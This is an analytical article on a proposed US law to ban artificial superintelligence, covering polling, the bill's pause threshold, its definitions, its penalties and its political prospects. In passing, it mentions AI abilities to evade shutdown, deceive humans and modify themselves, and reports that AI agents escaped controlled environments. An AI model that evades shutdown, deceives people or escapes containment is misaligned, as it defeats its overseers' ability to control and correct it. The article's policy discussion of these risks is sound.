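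Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites two later polls on related subjects. In a Politico poll, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and in a Gallup poll, 70 per cent opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. By her count, voters passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot. Most measures passed on either count, but Landes points out that voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Their votes may therefore not reflect opinions about superintelligence.

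Future polls may be harder to interpret because President Trump wants to call all AI "super intelligence". Some people may think of the chatbot on their phone when asked whether the government should ban superintelligence.

A poll is a weak form of consent, since answers change with the wording and the week's news. A legislative vote or a referendum would be more formal, but a simple majority can be narrow and short-lived, while the decision to build superintelligence may be irreversible. Countries already use stricter procedures for some lasting decisions. Amending the US Constitution, for example, normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A similar threshold, perhaps with two votes several years apart, would be a reasonable reading of "strong". A US vote would still leave out the roughly 96 per cent of people who live outside the United States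 and would face the same risk.

### From the statement to the bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily halt work on other advanced AI.

The sponsors' summaries of the bill include neither of the statement's conditions for lifting the ban. But a "permanent" law lasts only until Congress repeals it, which normally takes an ordinary vote and the president's signature. Elected politicians would decide when the public had consented. They could also lift the ban out of fear of China, without scientists agreeing that superintelligence was safe.

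The temporary halt has a different end point. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is ten times the level where the draft treaty's ban begins and a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. Leading models had already reached 10^25 operations by early 2025.

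A department could be ready long before anyone knew how to control the systems it regulated. The president would choose its head, with the Senate's approval. A president who wanted faster progress could appoint someone to write weak rules quickly, and one who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. During a long pause, better training methods would also make the threshold less effective, as would happen with Aguirre's cap and the treaty's limits.

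Stan reports that once the pause ended, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit plans before developing such a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, whose staff would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

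People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). A start-up would have to take that threat seriously, but Google might doubt that the government would carry it out, because dissolving Google would also deprive billions of people of their email, maps and search engine.

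### Two versions of the definition

The bill would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first compares the system with human ability. The second covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which the sponsors say includes overthrowing the federal government.

The sponsors have worded the comparison with people in two ways. Sanders and Casar's summary from the September announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" and does not mention modification.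 Stan also describes the bill text as requiring a system to beat people in most domains or tasks. Press releases leave out detail, so the sponsors may not have dropped the language on modification.

The earlier wording would ban much more than superintelligence. METR's *AGI* gives the common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that would match or exceed human-level abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. "A broad range" is a lower bar than "the vast majority", so a system could fall short of AGI and still count as superintelligence under the earlier wording. Even the later wording is broader than the 2025 statement's, which refers to significantly outperforming all humans at nearly everything, so a person could consistently sign the statement and oppose the bill.

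Neither wording specifies which humans to compare the system with. Suppose inspectors test a model on 100 kinds of intellectual work. It does better than a typical adult at 85, better than a typical professional in the field at 55, and better than the best person alive at ten. Under the press release's wording, the model is a superintelligence if compared with typical adults or professionals, but not if compared with the best people. Under the earlier wording, even the ten might count as a broad range if they extended from chemistry to contract law.

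### Applying the definition to four systems

The table applies both versions of the comparison with people, along with the computing threshold for the pause.

| System | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceeds" across "most domains" | Pause at 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Legal | Legal | Not affected |
| AlphaFold 2 | Legal | Legal | Not affected |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Probably banned | Depends on which people it has to beat | Affected |
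| Weaker model that someone can easily modify | Banned if the modified version would be | Legal until someone modifies it | Depends on how much computing its training used |

A chess engine is legal under either version, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. The same is true of AlphaFold 2, whose training used less than a thousandth of the computing that would trigger the pause. The pause would also not cover ESM3, the protein-design model that the draft treaty would prohibit without an exemption, because its training used only slightly more than 10^24 operations. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, and the bill's threshold would allow today's specialised biology systems.

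But a narrow system might violate other parts of the bill. A program that was superhuman only at breaking into computers could conceivably do enough damage to meet the definition based on disempowering humanity. Nobody could safely test this directly, so inspectors would have to judge from smaller experiments, such as attacks on a simulated power network.

Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, which would be a much milder rule. Taken literally, a ban on deception would cover a poker program that bluffs. A ban on helping to design biological weapons might cover a protein predictor, because its predictions can help someone design a medicine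 or a toxin. The department would need to define a minimum level of danger for each characteristic, or limit the rule to advanced systems.

In the press release, Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI that can develop new AI in place of humans. This targets recursive self-improvement, but agents already do much of the work on new models at OpenAI and Anthropic while people set the direction, so inspectors would have to decide how much human involvement was enough.

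Frontier models are the most important borderline case. The pause would clearly cover them, but whether they are already superintelligences depends on which tasks are chosen and which people they are compared with. OpenAI's latest Astra model can solve extremely hard problems, yet thezvi found it bad at working out what its user wanted. The classification matters because a company could eventually get permission to sell an advanced system, while the department would have to oversee the destruction of a superintelligence, even one already on sale.

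It is unclear what "easily" means for a weaker model. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 1 December 2026 Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download, and invited people to "fine-tune it, modify it". Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, training Ergo would take 10^25 operations at about 30 trillion tokens, so the pause would cover it only if Amazon trained it on at least that many.

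Suppose a model like this falls short of the definition when its maker releases it. A year later, researchers publish a cheap way to make it much more capable. Under the earlier summary's wording, the original model would then become illegal, although its maker had changed nothing and could not recall the copies. But without a rule on modification, a company could stop just short of superintelligence and let its customers make the remaining changes. Legislators could require developers to test for modifications that were known or reasonably foreseeable at release. That would close most of the loophole without punishing developers for discoveries they could not have expected.

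### Support from inside the laboratories and outside

Several current employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", though the bill would make it permanent. Their support is notable because they are criticising their employers' plans, but it does not show how many colleagues agree.

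In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls on governments to ban it now, before there is another warning. The campaign extends beyond the United States. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in Britain also seeks a ban.

Sanders's office argued in September that AI companies had promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise. That claim was too strong even then, since OpenAI had restricted work on Astra in August. The companies have since slowed further, but they still decide for themselves when to resume, and Casar objects that no other industry works this way. Amodei's proposed law would also take that final decision away from companies, though it would let them continue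 under inspection.

Some people who fear superintelligence do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed. He has called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi.

### Would a ban weaken American security?

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to preserve America's lead over China. Casar says the president wants to encourage the technology. *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2025), argues more cautiously that building superintelligence is risky but letting China build it first is even riskier.

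This argument depends on whether the winner could control what it built. Coming second could be a disaster for the United States if an American superintelligence would obey the American government, but if it would obey nobody, Americans would be no safer for having built it themselves. People who disagree about a ban are therefore often disagreeing about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

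The objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban. A ban on superintelligence would set the United States back very little while everyone is far from building one, but a pause at 10^25 operations would immediately stop its companies' main work. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. Setting up a cabinet department and writing its first rules could easily take longer. The bill would direct American officials to seek international agreements and use export controls to hold other countries back, but the pause would take effect even without an agreement. Sanders thinks one is possible, and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

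AI-assisted cyberattacks complicate the security argument. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that, according to Sanders, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had revealed more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Sanders treats this as a reason to stop making AI more capable. An opponent could reply that defenders need better AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. A pause would leave defenders with today's models. Those may be enough against attackers who have the same models, but not against a foreign government that kept improving its own.

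### Is superintelligence too vague for a law?

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terminology, finds that many terms for advanced AI lack clear distinctions and that people often use them interchangeably. This ambiguity is a more serious problem in criminal law than in research, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily.

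The pause largely avoids this problem because it applies above a fixed number of operations, 10^25. Any superintelligence that companies could build soon would almost certainly need more than that, so the pause would stop the work whether or not anyone could define superintelligence. The definition would matter most after the pause ended, and by then the department could have published a list of tests and qualifying scores. The vague definition is therefore worth rewriting, but it is a weak reason to reject any ban.

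An imprecise definition also does less harm when the law requires only an assessment. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the government assess systems that could match or exceed human cognition across most domains, work alone for long periods and potentially modify themselves to escape control. If officials read this definition too broadly, a company would face an unnecessary assessment, whereas the same mistake under the Sanders bill could lead to a prosecution.

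### The bill's prospects in December 2026

In September the bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that the Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill in the new session.

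Democratic control should make hearings and committee votes easier to get. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto anything that passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Democrats are not united behind a ban either. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, has called for basic inspections and safety standards agreed with China. The bill is therefore very unlikely to become law while Trump is president, unless he changes his mind or another disaster persuades Congress to support it.

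A narrower law has a better chance of passing than the ban. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up bills on AI oversight, after AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures, including a June order that set up a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. Congress could make that process compulsory without defining superintelligence.
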